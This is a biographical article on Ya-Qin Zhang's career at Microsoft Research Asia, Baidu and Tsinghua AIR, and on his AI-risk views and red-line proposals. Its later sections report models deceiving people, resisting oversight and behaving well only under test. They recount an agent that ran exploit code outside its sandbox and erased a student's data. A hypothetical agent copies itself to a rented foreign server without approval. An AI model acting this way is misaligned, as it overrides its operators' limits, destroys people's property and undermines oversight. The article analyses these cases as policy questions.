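# Ya-Qin Zhang: Microsoft Research Asia, Baidu, Tsinghua and AI safety

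## How Zhang ran Microsoft's research lab in Beijing

Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), born in 1966, is a Chinese-American computer scientist and technology executive. His early research was on video compression, which shrinks digital video so that networks can carry it. After earning a doctorate from George Washington University in 1989, he worked for the telephone company GTE and, from 1994, for Sarnoff, a large American research laboratory, according to the South China Morning Post's *Poaching of Microsoft's top China executive a coup for Baidu*. He joined Microsoft's new research lab in Beijing in January 1999 and ran it from August 2000 to early 2004. He stayed with Microsoft in other posts until 2014, was president of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019, and then moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he is founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In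 October 2023 he co-convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements warning of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

Those statements concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A red line is a behaviour or capability that developers should never let an AI system have.

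### Founding, succession and name

On 4 November 1998, Microsoft announced Microsoft Research China, its first research lab in Asia, with a budget of about $80 million over six years (Microsoft, 1998). The lab had five employees, and Microsoft planned to expand it to 100. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who had joined the company that July, led the lab. He wanted people to be able to talk to computers and write on them by hand. This aim had some urgency in China, where a script with more than 5,000 symbols made typing hard (Microsoft, 1998).

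Lee needed senior scientists, but many turned him down because they thought China had no environment for research. *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), which draws on interviews with the founders, reports that Lee telephoned Zhang, then 32 and running a laboratory at Sarnoff, and found him ready to come. (Whampoa was the academy that trained a generation of Chinese military officers.) Zhang joined as chief scientist and deputy head, and others in the United States noticed. Hongjiang Zhang, a multimedia researcher at Hewlett-Packard and no relation, moved to Beijing after Ya-Qin Zhang visited him at home to recruit him. Shipeng Li came from Ya-Qin Zhang's laboratory at Sarnoff. Lee later wrote in a blog post, quoted by the South China Morning Post, that Ya-Qin Zhang had "set an example for other outstanding Chinese scientists to follow".

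In August 2000 Microsoft promoted Lee to a vice presidency in the United States, and Zhang took over as managing director (Microsoft, 2000). Microsoft still called the lab Microsoft Research China on 17 October 2001 (Microsoft, 2001). A Microsoft timeline dates the change to Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) to 2001, and the South China Morning Post puts it in November of that year. Some biographies of Zhang give 2002, which is probably a mistake.

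### Hiring, freedom and rules

By the end of 1999, nearly 20 Chinese scientists had returned from abroad to lead the research groups. Most of their staff were new PhDs from Chinese universities. Zhang told The New York Times, in *Research labs power China's next boom* (2004), that the lab's first 50 openings drew tens of thousands of applications.

The recruits were able, but few had learned to write for an international audience. Harry Shum, who led the graphics group, read their theses and told Hongjiang Zhang that he had wanted to cry. Their papers opened with long preambles and rushed the analysis of the experiments. Senior researchers corrected the drafts themselves, and Wang reports that one paper could go through dozens of revisions. The training was harsh in Hongjiang Zhang's group, where an intern who accepted all his corrections without reading them got a torrent of curses.

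Researchers had considerable freedom to choose their projects. Microsoft told them, like staff at its other labs, to pursue technologies that might matter in five to ten years. The corporate budget funded their work, so they didn't have to write grant proposals. Eric Chang, an early recruit, later told Microsoft that researchers at other companies could spend 30 to 80 percent of their time lobbying for funds. Still, several researchers told The New York Times that they felt like untested outsiders within the company and were especially eager to find uses for their results.

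Zhang's influence on the lab is clearest in its publishing rules. Researchers could publish only in the top five international conferences and journals, Wang reports, and Zhang did not want them competing for Chinese prizes or entering the assessment system for China's academicians. Chinese institutions rewarded the number of papers in the main citation indexes, and he feared that his staff would learn to produce a lot of second-rate work. Such a rule needs managers who can judge research without counting papers, and Ji-Rong Wen, then a young researcher at the lab, thought its leaders could do this because they were scientists who knew the details and could see the value of a single paper that had taken two or three years.

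Shum's group had its first paper accepted at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, in 2000. Zhang congratulated them and proposed, half joking, that the number of accepted papers should grow exponentially and reach eight by 2003. It reached seven, which tied the lab with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the most. Microsoft had no say over what the conference accepted, so this is better evidence than most of the lab's statistics, though it covers only one field and the work was Shum's.

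### Universities

The lab spent a fifth of its annual budget on university research across Asia, some of it in areas where the company had no particular interest, according to Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003). On the original plan of $80 million over six years, that share would come to roughly $2.7 million a year. Microsoft (2002) reported that more than 200 doctoral candidates had been interns and that 59 students held fellowships, each with a monthly stipend, the chance of a summer at the lab and a yearly trip to an international conference. Thirty of the lab's roughly 100 researchers held guest professorships and supervised PhD students in China. The lab also had joint laboratories with four universities.

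Zhang maintained two of the lab's main ties to Chinese science, both of which began under Lee. One was an agreement signed in June 1999 with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state body that funds basic research. The other was the "Computing in the 21st Century" conference, first held the same year. By October 2001 nearly 10,000 researchers, professors and students had attended the conference, and its speakers had included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The theme that year was "intelligent computing", with machine learning as one of five topics, and Bill Gates spoke. In an interview with Microsoft on the eve of the conference, Zhang described the lab's purpose as "serving China from within Microsoft" and building a bridge between Chinese and foreign scholars.

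Microsoft had its own reasons to fund the lab's academic ties. Buderi and Huang (2007) explain in *Guanxi (The Art of Relationships)* that Chinese leaders expected foreign firms to train students and workers, and that firms needed good relations with officials and universities because of the state's hold on education, the media and markets. A conference that filled a stadium with students helped Microsoft recruit and improved its standing with the education ministry.

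### From a research result to a product

Many corporate labs fail at technology transfer, the movement of a research result from a lab into a product. AutoMovie, a feature of the Movie Maker 2 program in Windows XP, is an example of a successful transfer from the Beijing lab, which Microsoft described in its anniversary article.

People filmed hours of holidays and birthdays and never edited them. Movie Maker's developers in the United States already used software from the Beijing lab that split a long video into separate shots. They wanted the program to choose and trim the shots too, and set the result to music. Hongjiang Zhang's team began by studying and classifying amateur footage to find out what separated good shots from bad. They found that when amateurs pan across a scene and then hold the camera steady, they have usually stopped on what interests them. The team also wrote algorithms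 to find the beat in a piece of music. The finished software picked the best shots, cut them to the exact length of a song and matched the transitions to its tempo.

Ian Mercer, who managed the product, tried it on a friend's bad holiday video. It cut the video from 40 minutes to five and featured the friend's child rather than the other children in the room. This was one informal test, and Mercer had an interest in the product's success. He also said that Movie Maker had been losing reviews to competitors and was now winning them, which is more useful evidence, though it also comes from the product's manager.

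A product team was already asking for AutoMovie. Many other inventions had no such team, so the lab changed its organisation several times, as MIT Technology Review's *Getting from 'R' to 'D'* (2005) describes. At first the lab assigned two engineers to each of about a dozen projects to build demonstrations. This became too rigid when some projects needed five or more. In late 2001, a year into Zhang's directorship, the lab pooled the engineers in a Technology Transfer Group and assigned them to projects as needed. Developers met product teams, found out what those teams needed and helped the researchers build prototypes. Microsoft's other labs later set up similar groups.

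Even so, good work could stall because a product group liked an invention but had nobody free to test and refine it, or because the invention arrived at the wrong point in the release schedule. In November 2002, at a retreat for the lab's leaders in Zhuhai, near Macao, Zhang came up with the idea of a separate, larger organisation to finish what the researchers started. A few days later he wrote it up for Rick Rashid, who ran Microsoft's research worldwide. Rashid took a detailed plan to Gates and asked for a 50 percent increase in the Beijing staff. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, then removed the limit on staff and decided that the product groups should pay, since they would benefit most.

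Ballmer's decision gave researchers and engineers different incentives. Researchers kept their corporate money and their time for long-term work. Engineers worked for paying customers inside the company, who had a stake in seeing each project finished. When Microsoft announced the new Advanced Technology Center on 3 November 2003, Zhang publicly justified it by the same division of labour, saying it would let researchers "remain focused on solving the hard problems" (Microsoft, 2003).

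The center opened with 20 employees and planned to have 80 engineers and developers within a year. By late 2004, under Hongjiang Zhang, it had around 100 employees and some 17 major projects. New graduates found it hard to work with colleagues 16 hours away, and harder to say no to them and avoid promising too much. Henry Chesbrough, who studies innovation at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that Chinese firms might lure the engineers away, because the engineers had product skills and none of the comforts of research. Ya-Qin Zhang, who had created the center, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a super success". He knew its work well but was not a neutral judge, because by then he ran Microsoft's mobile-device division, the center's biggest customer.

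### What the figures are worth

For the lab's fifth anniversary, Microsoft reported that it had produced more than 750 papers and 72 technologies used in products, or about 12 papers and 1.2 technologies a month. Microsoft put the number of researchers at 170 in its press release and at 150 in a feature dated one day later. Either figure gives between four and five papers per researcher, although many of the staff had been there for only part of the period. The lab was also publishing faster. Its total in October 2002 had been a little over 500, so roughly a third of the papers came in the last year, about two for each researcher.

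The product figure is less reliable. Microsoft did not define what counted as a "technology", and its examples ranged from the handwriting software in the Tablet PC, a pen-operated computer, to a writing aid in the Chinese edition of Office. The company also did not publish how many attempted transfers failed.

In June 2004 MIT Technology Review put the lab on its cover as "The World's Hottest Computer Lab". The editor's letter in that issue repeated the figure of some 70 innovations and compared the lab with others, drawing on visits to three dozen corporate labs. The editor wrote that foreign labs tend to have low status in their own firms, and that at least three had failed because they were minor players in their fields. Beijing had enough money and people, and it led the company in graphics and wireless multimedia. The editor thought it mattered most that Microsoft had promoted both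 Lee and Zhang to senior jobs at headquarters, which motivated the staff and tied the lab to the product groups. That may be right about Lee, but Zhang was promoted in 2004, too late to explain anything in the lab's first five years.

The editor was Robert Buderi, who then wrote *Guanxi* with Gregory Huang, a former senior writer at the magazine. Much of the outside reporting in English therefore comes from two people with close access to the lab. A reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2006) called the book "a hymn praising Microsoft's foresight". Huang wrote about the lab again in 2008 in Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing*, and the totals in that article show how much came after Zhang.

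| Date | Research staff | Papers so far | Technologies in products so far | Interns so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | about 100 | – | – | – | Microsoft |
| October 2002 | about 100 | over 500 | – | over 200 | Microsoft |
| November 2003 | 150 or 170 | over 750 | 72 | – | Microsoft; Microsoft |
| November 2004 | – | – | close to 100 | 1,500 | Buderi and Huang |
| November 2008 | about 350, with engineers | about 3,000 | over 250 | 2,500 | Xconomy |

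About three quarters of the first decade's papers, and a slightly smaller share of the product technologies, date from after November 2003. Shum ran the lab for most of that time, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon ran it after him. Lee had founded the lab, hired its first group leaders and established its ties with the universities before Zhang took charge. Zhang's own contributions were the recruiting he did as chief scientist, the publishing rules, the idea for the Advanced Technology Center and, according to Buderi and Huang, the start of research on wireless networking. He also led the lab as it grew from a start-up into an established lab, with group leaders who did much of the work that made it famous.

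### The lab's people, and its critics

The lab probably influenced China most through the people who left it. Wang reports that by 2016 more than 4,800 interns had worked at the lab, more than 500 alumni were at large Chinese technology companies, and over 100 were teaching at leading universities. Jian Wang, whose team helped the Tablet PC distinguish handwriting from drawing, later built Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Hongjiang Zhang became chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and Wen became a dean at Renmin University. According to its head, Ming Zhou, the natural-language group alone trained more than 500 students.

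The lab's contribution to these careers is hard to measure, because it chose from the best students in the country and many would have done well anywhere. But before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in the field. Few places in China could have taught students how to get papers accepted there, and those who learned at the lab then taught others. Zhang directed the lab only in the early part of this period, and most of the interns came later.

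The lab's ties to Chinese universities later drew criticism in the United States. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that the lab's researchers had written AI papers with academics from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military controls. American senators attacked the collaboration. Microsoft replied that the research complied with American and local law and that the company published the results for everyone to use.

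## Later posts at Microsoft, Baidu and Tsinghua

Zhang left the lab in early 2004, fifteen years before that dispute, to run a business with its own profit-and-loss account at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

### Mobile software in Redmond

As a corporate vice president, Zhang headed the Mobile and Embedded Devices division. It made Windows CE, an operating system for small devices, and the Windows Mobile software for phones and handheld organisers. In the nine months to March 2005, the division lost $32 million on sales of $240 million, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Windows Mobile and Visual Studio Sync Up* (2005), though sales were growing and the losses shrinking. Zhang sought to compete with Nokia, a $37 billion company that dominated smartphones, by licensing the same software to many handset makers. He thought they would not want to depend on a competitor's system. He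 cited market researchers who ranked Microsoft first in organisers, with 43 percent, and second in smartphone operating systems.

The division's main release in his time was Windows Mobile 5.0, which Gates presented in May 2005. It took about 1,000 engineers two years to build, since it had to run on many companies' phones and networks and support software from outside programmers. Some of the camera software and network simulation tools came from Beijing. Zhang told the magazine that 90 percent of the work took place in Redmond and "started long before I arrived", so the release is weak evidence about his management. He had left the division by 2007, when Apple released the iPhone and Windows Mobile began to lose its market.

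### The China research and development group

In January 2006 Microsoft put its Chinese research and engineering units under one new organisation, the China Research and Development Group, and made Zhang its head. United Press International's *Microsoft China braces for Google* (2006) reported that analysts saw the move as a defence against Google, which had just hired Kai-Fu Lee to run its own Chinese center. Zhang said Microsoft made the change because the units needed to communicate better to develop products for the local market.

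The group had a budget of about $100 million a year and contained the Beijing lab, the Advanced Technology Center and several engineering units. The lab employed a minority of the group's staff. Most of the others worked on products and followed the release schedules of Microsoft's business divisions.

The group started with 700 or 800 people and had 1,500 by September 2007. That month the head of Microsoft's business in Greater China resigned, and Microsoft made Zhang acting chief executive for the region on top of his existing job (Microsoft, 2007). By late 2011 the group, which Microsoft had renamed Asia-Pacific in January 2010, had 3,000 staff and another 7,000 people on contract. The 2006 plan had allowed for as many as 4,600 staff by then.

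The group did less well at making products for China. Zhang told Moody (2011), in *Time of transformation*, that his original plan for Gates and Steve Ballmer was for 50 percent of development to eventually serve China and other emerging markets. Five years later, 90 percent of the work was for global products, including some of the technology in Kinect, the motion-sensing device for the Xbox. He called this "a little behind", but also said that Microsoft had no products made only for the Chinese market and that he had strongly criticized this internally.

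Later biographies attribute more to him. *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, credits him with founding a group of more than 8,000 scientists and engineers and leading a start-up programme whose 300 companies are worth over $20 billion. The group grew to that size after he left, and the companies' founders are responsible for much of their value.

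### Baidu

Zhang joined Baidu in September 2014 as a president, a title that suggests more authority than he had. He did not join as the president of the company, as Shen (2019) clarified in a correction to her article on his retirement for the news site TechNode. Robin Li, the founder, was chief executive throughout Zhang's time there. From January 2017 Lu Qi, another former Microsoft executive, was president and chief operating officer, and set the strategy of turning Baidu from a search company into an AI company.

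At Baidu, Zhang first looked after new businesses such as finance and education, and the company's expansion abroad. In his last two years there he moved to cloud computing, AI services for companies, chips and quantum computing. He also became head of Baidu's American research affiliate in March 2017. His slogan for the cloud business was "ABC", for AI, big data and cloud computing. Baidu would sell companies data analysis and AI along with the rented computers to run them on. 机器之心's *张亚勤正式加盟清华大学,任「智能科学」讲席教授* (2020) quotes Li's farewell letter, which credited Zhang with bringing these services together and selling them faster. The letter came from his employer and is not an independent assessment.

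By then, growth in advertising, Baidu's main business, had slowed, and users were moving to ByteDance. ByteDance's short-video app Douyin had more than 300 million monthly users in February 2019, compared with 79 million for Baidu's Haokan. In March 2019, Li announced a retirement plan for senior executives to make room for younger managers, and Zhang was the first to take it. Dai reports in *Baidu to speed up promotion of younger talent* that Li said Zhang wanted more time with his family. Zhang left that October.

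### Apollo

Before 2017 Baidu had two groups working on self-driving cars. Zhang led the one for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. Wang Jin led the one for "level 4" cars, which need no such person within a set area. According to 42HOW's *Lu Qi's departure*, the groups communicated poorly and competed for carmakers' attention. Baidu and BMW, the best-known of those carmakers, had already ended their joint research in November 2016. In March 2017 Lu merged the two groups and ran the combined group himself, and Wang left to start his own company.

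The merged group launched Apollo a month later, a set of open-source software that anyone can download, change and put in a car. One part locates the car by comparing what its sensors detect with a detailed map. Other parts identify nearby vehicles and people, predict where they will go, plan a path and send commands to the steering and brakes. Baidu also published a list of suitable sensors and computers, and offered maps and simulated test drives through its cloud.

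A carmaker or parts supplier that joins gets years of software work for little or nothing, and can spend its own money on the vehicle. In return, partners provide cars, components, driving data and engineering time. Baidu gets a wider range of test conditions than its own fleet could provide, and a market for its paid maps and cloud services. The arrangement suits a company that doesn't make cars, but a carmaker that uses the software may come to depend on Baidu for the most valuable part of the vehicle.

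Zhang took over supervision of Apollo when Lu stepped back in May 2018. Investors reacted badly to the change, and Baidu's shares fell about 9.5 percent in a day, the sharpest drop in almost three years, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside* (2018). By July 2019 Baidu had more than 100 licences for road tests in China, and it announced partnerships with Geely and Toyota, Fortune (2019) reported. One of the licences was a Beijing certificate for driving in complex city traffic. Zhang also chaired the alliance of Apollo partners, which had over 160 members according to one of his biographies and over 200 according to later ones. The licence and membership figures do not show how many cars drove themselves or how well.

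Commercial success came slowly. When Baidu replaced the head of its driving group in November 2023, TechNode's *Baidu names new head of autonomous driving in reality check* (2023) still described technical and business obstacles to widespread use. Baidu's driverless taxi service has grown since. Zhang supervised Apollo for less than a year and a half, after Lu had launched it and while Li remained its most prominent promoter. His clearest contribution is therefore probably recruiting industrial partners, which Li's letter also singled out.

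### The Partnership on AI

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-led body in which companies and non-profit groups work on responsible uses of the technology. Speaking for Baidu in the partnership's announcement, Zhang said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought" and that developers should consider them at the start of every project. He added that the effects of AI cross borders and that Baidu hoped to learn from its international peers.

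This is an early public statement by Zhang on AI safety, made five years before the first IDAIS meeting. In it he calls for international cooperation, as he has continued to do, but does not mention loss of control or extinction. The safety work Baidu offered as evidence was a July 2018 report on its self-driving cars. Quartz's *Chinese search giant Baidu says it cares about what AI does* described the company as an odd candidate because of its reputation for valuing speed over the consequences for society.

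Baidu left the partnership in 2020, some months after Zhang left Baidu. It cited the membership fees and its finances, but the fees were small for a company of its size. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that each corporate member paid in the low to mid six figures, and Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. Relations between the United States and China had worsened by then, and no other Chinese company had joined.

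### Why Tsinghua founded AIR, and who pays for it

Tsinghua appointed Zhang to a chair at the end of 2019 and asked him to set up an institute, AIR, which opened on 1 December 2020. Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Establishment and Contract Signing Ceremony Was Held* (2021) records that the university's president, Qiu Yong, described a three-part plan at the ceremony: an institute founded in 2018 would do basic AI research, one founded in June 2020 would study international governance, and AIR would work with industry. Zhang is also an academic member of the governance institute, but the university did not give AIR the task of studying governance.

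Zhang wanted research that companies could use. In 2021 he told the reporter 勃潺, in *独家对话张亚勤*, that somebody had to do the basic work and connect it with industry, and that he was no longer mainly concerned with return on investment. He hired accordingly, and by 2022, 78 percent of AIR's research team had worked in industrial research and development, several of them at Microsoft. Hongjiang Zhang, who had been at the Beijing lab in its early days, later became a visiting professor.

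Companies pay for much of AIR's work. At the opening, Zhang signed contracts with Lenovo, the software company AsiaInfo, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and his former employer Baidu. The data-centre operator GDS has funded named professorships since 2021, and a foundation of the electronics company Xiaomi has supported nearly 20 projects that AIR chose itself. In late 2024 the carmaker BYD commissioned a driver-assistance system, the video company Kuaishou commissioned work on image generation, and ByteDance opened a joint laboratory with AIR for large language models. AIR also takes part in state research programmes and has an innovation centre in Wuxi, near Shanghai, where city officials attend the management committee. AIR's half-yearly reports list these backers but not the sums.

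Zhang apparently is still dean of Tsinghua AIR. The institute's *Ya-Qin Zhang* gives his title as "Founding Dean", but another of its pages calls him "Dean", as did the technology news site 钛媒体 in *张亚勤：开源与“词元经济学”驱动，中国AI出口优势显现* (June 2026). Liu Yang, one of the four founding scientists, was executive dean by October 2024 and probably does more of the daily management. Zhang still supervises doctoral students and takes part in robotics research.

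### What AIR has produced

AIR first planned to work on self-driving cars, connected devices and brain-inspired computing. Green computing and life science soon became main areas, followed by language models and robots. In June 2025 AIR released a new version of ApolloFM, an open-source driving system, and reported agreements with more than ten companies. That month it also released DrugCLIP, which looks for possible drugs by turning proteins and molecules into lists of numbers and finding close matches. AIR reported that this is a million times faster than traditional screening. A spin-off company is testing AI doctors for use in hospitals.

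The work on data-centre cooling has the most direct commercial use. AIR and GDS used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control equipment from records of its past operation, without experimenting on live machines and risking overheated servers. In a large commercial data centre, the system ran safely for more than 2,000 hours and cut the energy used for air cooling by 14 to 21 percent. AIR had previously reported a slightly more favourable saving of over 20 percent. Two thousand hours is only about twelve weeks, and cooling needs change with the seasons, so the savings over a full year may differ.

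DAPO, which AIR and ByteDance released in March 2025, is a method for training language models to reason. Zhang is one of the paper's more than 30 authors. The model writes a group of answers to the same mathematics problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's advantage, A, measures how it did against the rest of its group:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

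Training raises the probability of words in answers with a positive A and lowers it for words in answers with a negative A. To keep the model from changing too fast, earlier methods stop adjusting a word's probability once the ratio of new to old leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This restricts rare words most. A word with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent in one update, so the model soon stops trying unusual approaches. DAPO sets the two limits separately and raises the upper one to 1.28. It also discards any problem where the answers are all right or all wrong, because every A is then zero and the model learns nothing. It draws new problems until the batch is full.

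AIR and ByteDance applied this to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The resulting model scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's model built on the same base had scored 47 percent with twice as many training steps. The three-point difference is about one question, so the shorter training matters more than the higher score. The team published its code and data, and other researchers cited the paper 141 times within two months.

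### Safety research at AIR

AIR's reports for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 list no projects on loss of control, dangerous capabilities or other risks particular to frontier AI. The earlier report lists the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, under academic exchange, along with Zhang's other conferences and speeches. These reports are lists of highlights and could leave out smaller studies. Some of AIR's applied work involves safety in the ordinary sense, such as keeping a car on the road or a server from overheating.

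AIR's work on capabilities is much easier to find. Besides DAPO, AIR worked with DeepSeek in April 2025 on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They improved the scores by letting the reward model do more computation on each answer. Reward models can help train an AI system to behave as its developers intend, so the research might have some use for safety, but AIR presented it as a gain in performance. AIR also built software agents with Alibaba's cloud business and a system that attempts research problems in mathematics. Zhang's institute was thus helping several of China's leading AI developers make their models more capable in the same years that he was signing warnings about where such models could lead.

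## What Zhang says about the risks of AI

Zhang talked about AI ethics at a World Economic Forum session in January 2021, where he first asked for awareness at the very top of an organisation (Tsinghua AIR, 2021). In June 2023, on a panel called "Generative AI: Friend or Foe", he was mostly enthusiastic. He said that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test and that generative AI offered a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can (Tsinghua AIR, *2023夏季达沃斯*, 2023). In 2024 he wrote about threats to human survival.

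### The risks he names

Zhang's fullest list of AI risks, in an undated Chinese text from 2024 on the website of Tsinghua AIR, has three levels. The first is false information. Models can imitate voices, pictures and video, and people had already impersonated Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the American election campaign. The second arises when AI spreads from information into machines and living bodies, where a model that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands could do great harm. Zhang expected this risk to grow exponentially as finance, the military and decision-making systems came to depend on large models. The third is existential risk, which he compared with nuclear weapons and pandemics.

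The list is ordered from least to most severe and gives no probabilities. It also puts misuse and loss of control on the same level, although they need different remedies. For example, access controls can keep a terrorist from using a model, but they don't help with a model that resists its operator.

On 24 March 2024, Zhang told the China Development Forum in Beijing that the risk was still manageable but would rise quickly once AI reached the physical and biological worlds, according to Yicai's *10% of AI budget should be earmarked for risk, Tsinghua professor says*.

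A year later he gave a different ranking. At the Boao Forum in March 2025, Chen (2025) asked him to name the biggest risk in AI development, in the Global Times interview *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访*. Zhang chose "AI separation" (AI隔离), in which countries use geopolitical means to divide the world into isolated AI systems. He said the technical risks could all be overcome. He also said that people should start taking AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks a divided world could not manage the technical dangers, but he did not make that argument.

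Zhang was more specific in late 2025, in *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), a signed editorial for the journal Science & Technology Review. He wrote that the risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from "low" to "medium", but did not say whose scale this was. He also wrote that models were deceiving people, escaping constraints and resisting human oversight, especially when developers released new versions. He expected the spread of agents, AI systems that plan and act for themselves, to make behaviour hard to predict and to set off chain reactions. He thought the world's ability to coordinate a response was weakening, but he did not mention extinction.

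By June 2026 his tone was lighter. In a video interview with the journalist Yang Lan, he sorted the dangers into technical, human and systemic risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has compared developing AI to raising a tiger. Zhang was confident that people could make the tiger "cute and obedient", according to 中金在线's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026). That article promotes a series sponsored by China Mobile, so it may omit less optimistic remarks.

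Over these two years, Zhang described the technical dangers in more detail and talked less about extinction, though he has not withdrawn his earlier warning.

### When he expects human-level AI

Zhang defines AGI as AI that outperforms more than 95 percent of people on the great majority of tasks. He expects it to arrive in three stages: first information intelligence, which covers language, images and video; then physical intelligence, meaning robots and driverless cars; and finally biological intelligence, which connects models to brains and bodies. In *人工智能发展的一些观点*, an essay dated 6 June 2024, he estimated that the stages would take up to five, ten and twenty years respectively.

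| Statement | Time to AGI | Implied years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, after 10 March | 10 or even 20 years | 2034–2044 | Tsinghua AIR |
| 6 June 2024 | 15–20 years | 2039–2044 | Zhang's essay |
| March 2025 | 15–20 years | 2040–2045 | Chen |

Zhang's forecast has barely changed, except that in 2024 he made the earliest date in its range later. He repeated the same number of years in 2025, which also pushed the calendar date a year later. By contrast, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who convened IDAIS with him, said in July 2025 that AGI was coming faster than expected, as Jin (2025) reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

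Much of the difference may come from Zhang's definition of AGI, which requires brain–computer interfaces. Few other forecasters would include them. He expects AI to match people at language, images and video by about 2030, and many of the dangers he lists, such as deception and help with weapons, don't depend on robots.

His evidence also points to an earlier date for work done on a computer. In the late 2025 editorial, he wrote that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) in 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years.

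Zhang has a reasonable explanation for why robots should take longer. In June 2026 he told 海若镜 and 巴芮 (2026), in *对话张亚勤*, that the internet had supplied decades of text and pictures for training, while data about the physical world are scarce and scattered. More computing power does not by itself produce a better mechanical hand. He said general-purpose household robots were perhaps ten years or more away. In March 2025 he had expected robots to outnumber people within about ten years. He may have become more cautious since then, though the earlier forecast included industrial robots.

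### What he wants done

Zhang's June 2024 essay makes five proposals: a tiered system for models; labels and legal responsibility; funding for risk research; red lines; and international coordination.

Under the first, regulators would leave ordinary models largely alone and test frontier models for safety and reliability, with stricter rules for uses such as medicine and driving. In the other 2024 text, Zhang added compulsory registration for any system above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. Developers, sellers and users would have to register, so governments would know which powerful systems exist. He said officials should not wait for engineers to finish the technology, because by then it might be too late. The threshold is hard to set. Developers keep getting more out of smaller models, so a limit based on size would soon miss dangerous ones, while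 a limit based on capability depends on tests that a model might pass by hiding what it can do.

Zhang proposed that companies label AI-generated content and digital humans much as they label advertisements, though he conceded that advertising labels had become less noticeable over the years. Firms that want to obey the law would add the labels, but a forger running a downloaded model can leave them out.

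Zhang also argues that every robot or software agent should have a legal owner. He calls robots "subordinate" entities and says each must be tied to a person, company or other legal body that is responsible for any damage it causes. At Boao on 25 March 2026, he called 2026 the first year of AI agents and again said that every agent needed a clear responsible entity, according to GMT8 Press's *Zhang Yaqin* (2026).

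Chinese officials are considering similar rules. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, called for digital identities that would make agents recognisable, verifiable and traceable. Yu also said that agents cannot bear legal liability themselves. The standards committee TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of China's internet regulator, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Neither is evidence that Zhang persuaded anyone, since holding an owner responsible is an obvious idea.

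In the same newspaper article, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, a closed environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's own computer instead and erased all the data. Knowing whose agent it was did not prevent the loss. Liability may make owners more careful, but it does not stop an agent while it is causing harm.

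Zhang's best-known proposal is that companies, state foundations and research institutes put at least 10 percent of what they invest in large models into research on the risks. He wants both technical research and policy studies, with explainable models as one aim. A percentage is easy to remember, and the funding would grow with the industry, but a company could game the target by counting its spam filters and customer-service fixes. Zhang has not said who would decide what counts or audit the spending. He wrote in 2024 that AIR had made significant progress in risk research, but its later reports list no such work.

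Zhang's red lines follow those of the IDAIS statement signed in Beijing in March 2024. Under them, an AI system may make copies of itself or upgrade itself only if people have expressly agreed and taken part, and it may not gain undue power. If a system crosses a line, its operators must shut down the system and all its copies at once, and governments should cooperate to ensure that they can.

### An agent that copies itself abroad

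Suppose a freight company in Shenzhen runs an agent on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The agent's job is to keep bookings moving. To protect itself from a power cut, it rents a server in Frankfurt with the company's credit card and copies the model and its own instructions there, all without anyone's approval.

The agent has crossed Zhang's first red line. If it carries a registered identity, investigators can trace it to the company, which is liable and switches off the original. The copy is harder to shut down because a Chinese regulator cannot give orders to a German data centre. Someone in Germany has to find the right server and have the authority to close it. Zhang's call for cooperation between governments matters most here, but he has not described the treaty, agency or emergency procedure that would provide it.

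The data centre may also have no reason to raise an alarm, because the agent looks like any other paying customer. If the copy drops its identity, the link to Shenzhen is lost. Thousands of other firms may lawfully run the same model, and Zhang does not say whether an order to close "all copies" would cover only the runaway agent's descendants or every installation in the world.

Prevention would have to come earlier, from the tests in his first proposal. Evaluators could give the model money, passwords and a simulated network and see whether it copies itself. Failing would justify holding back the release, but passing would be weaker evidence because a model might recognise the simulation and behave well. The 10 percent would be well spent on improving these tests.

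### Open models, rivalry and slowing down

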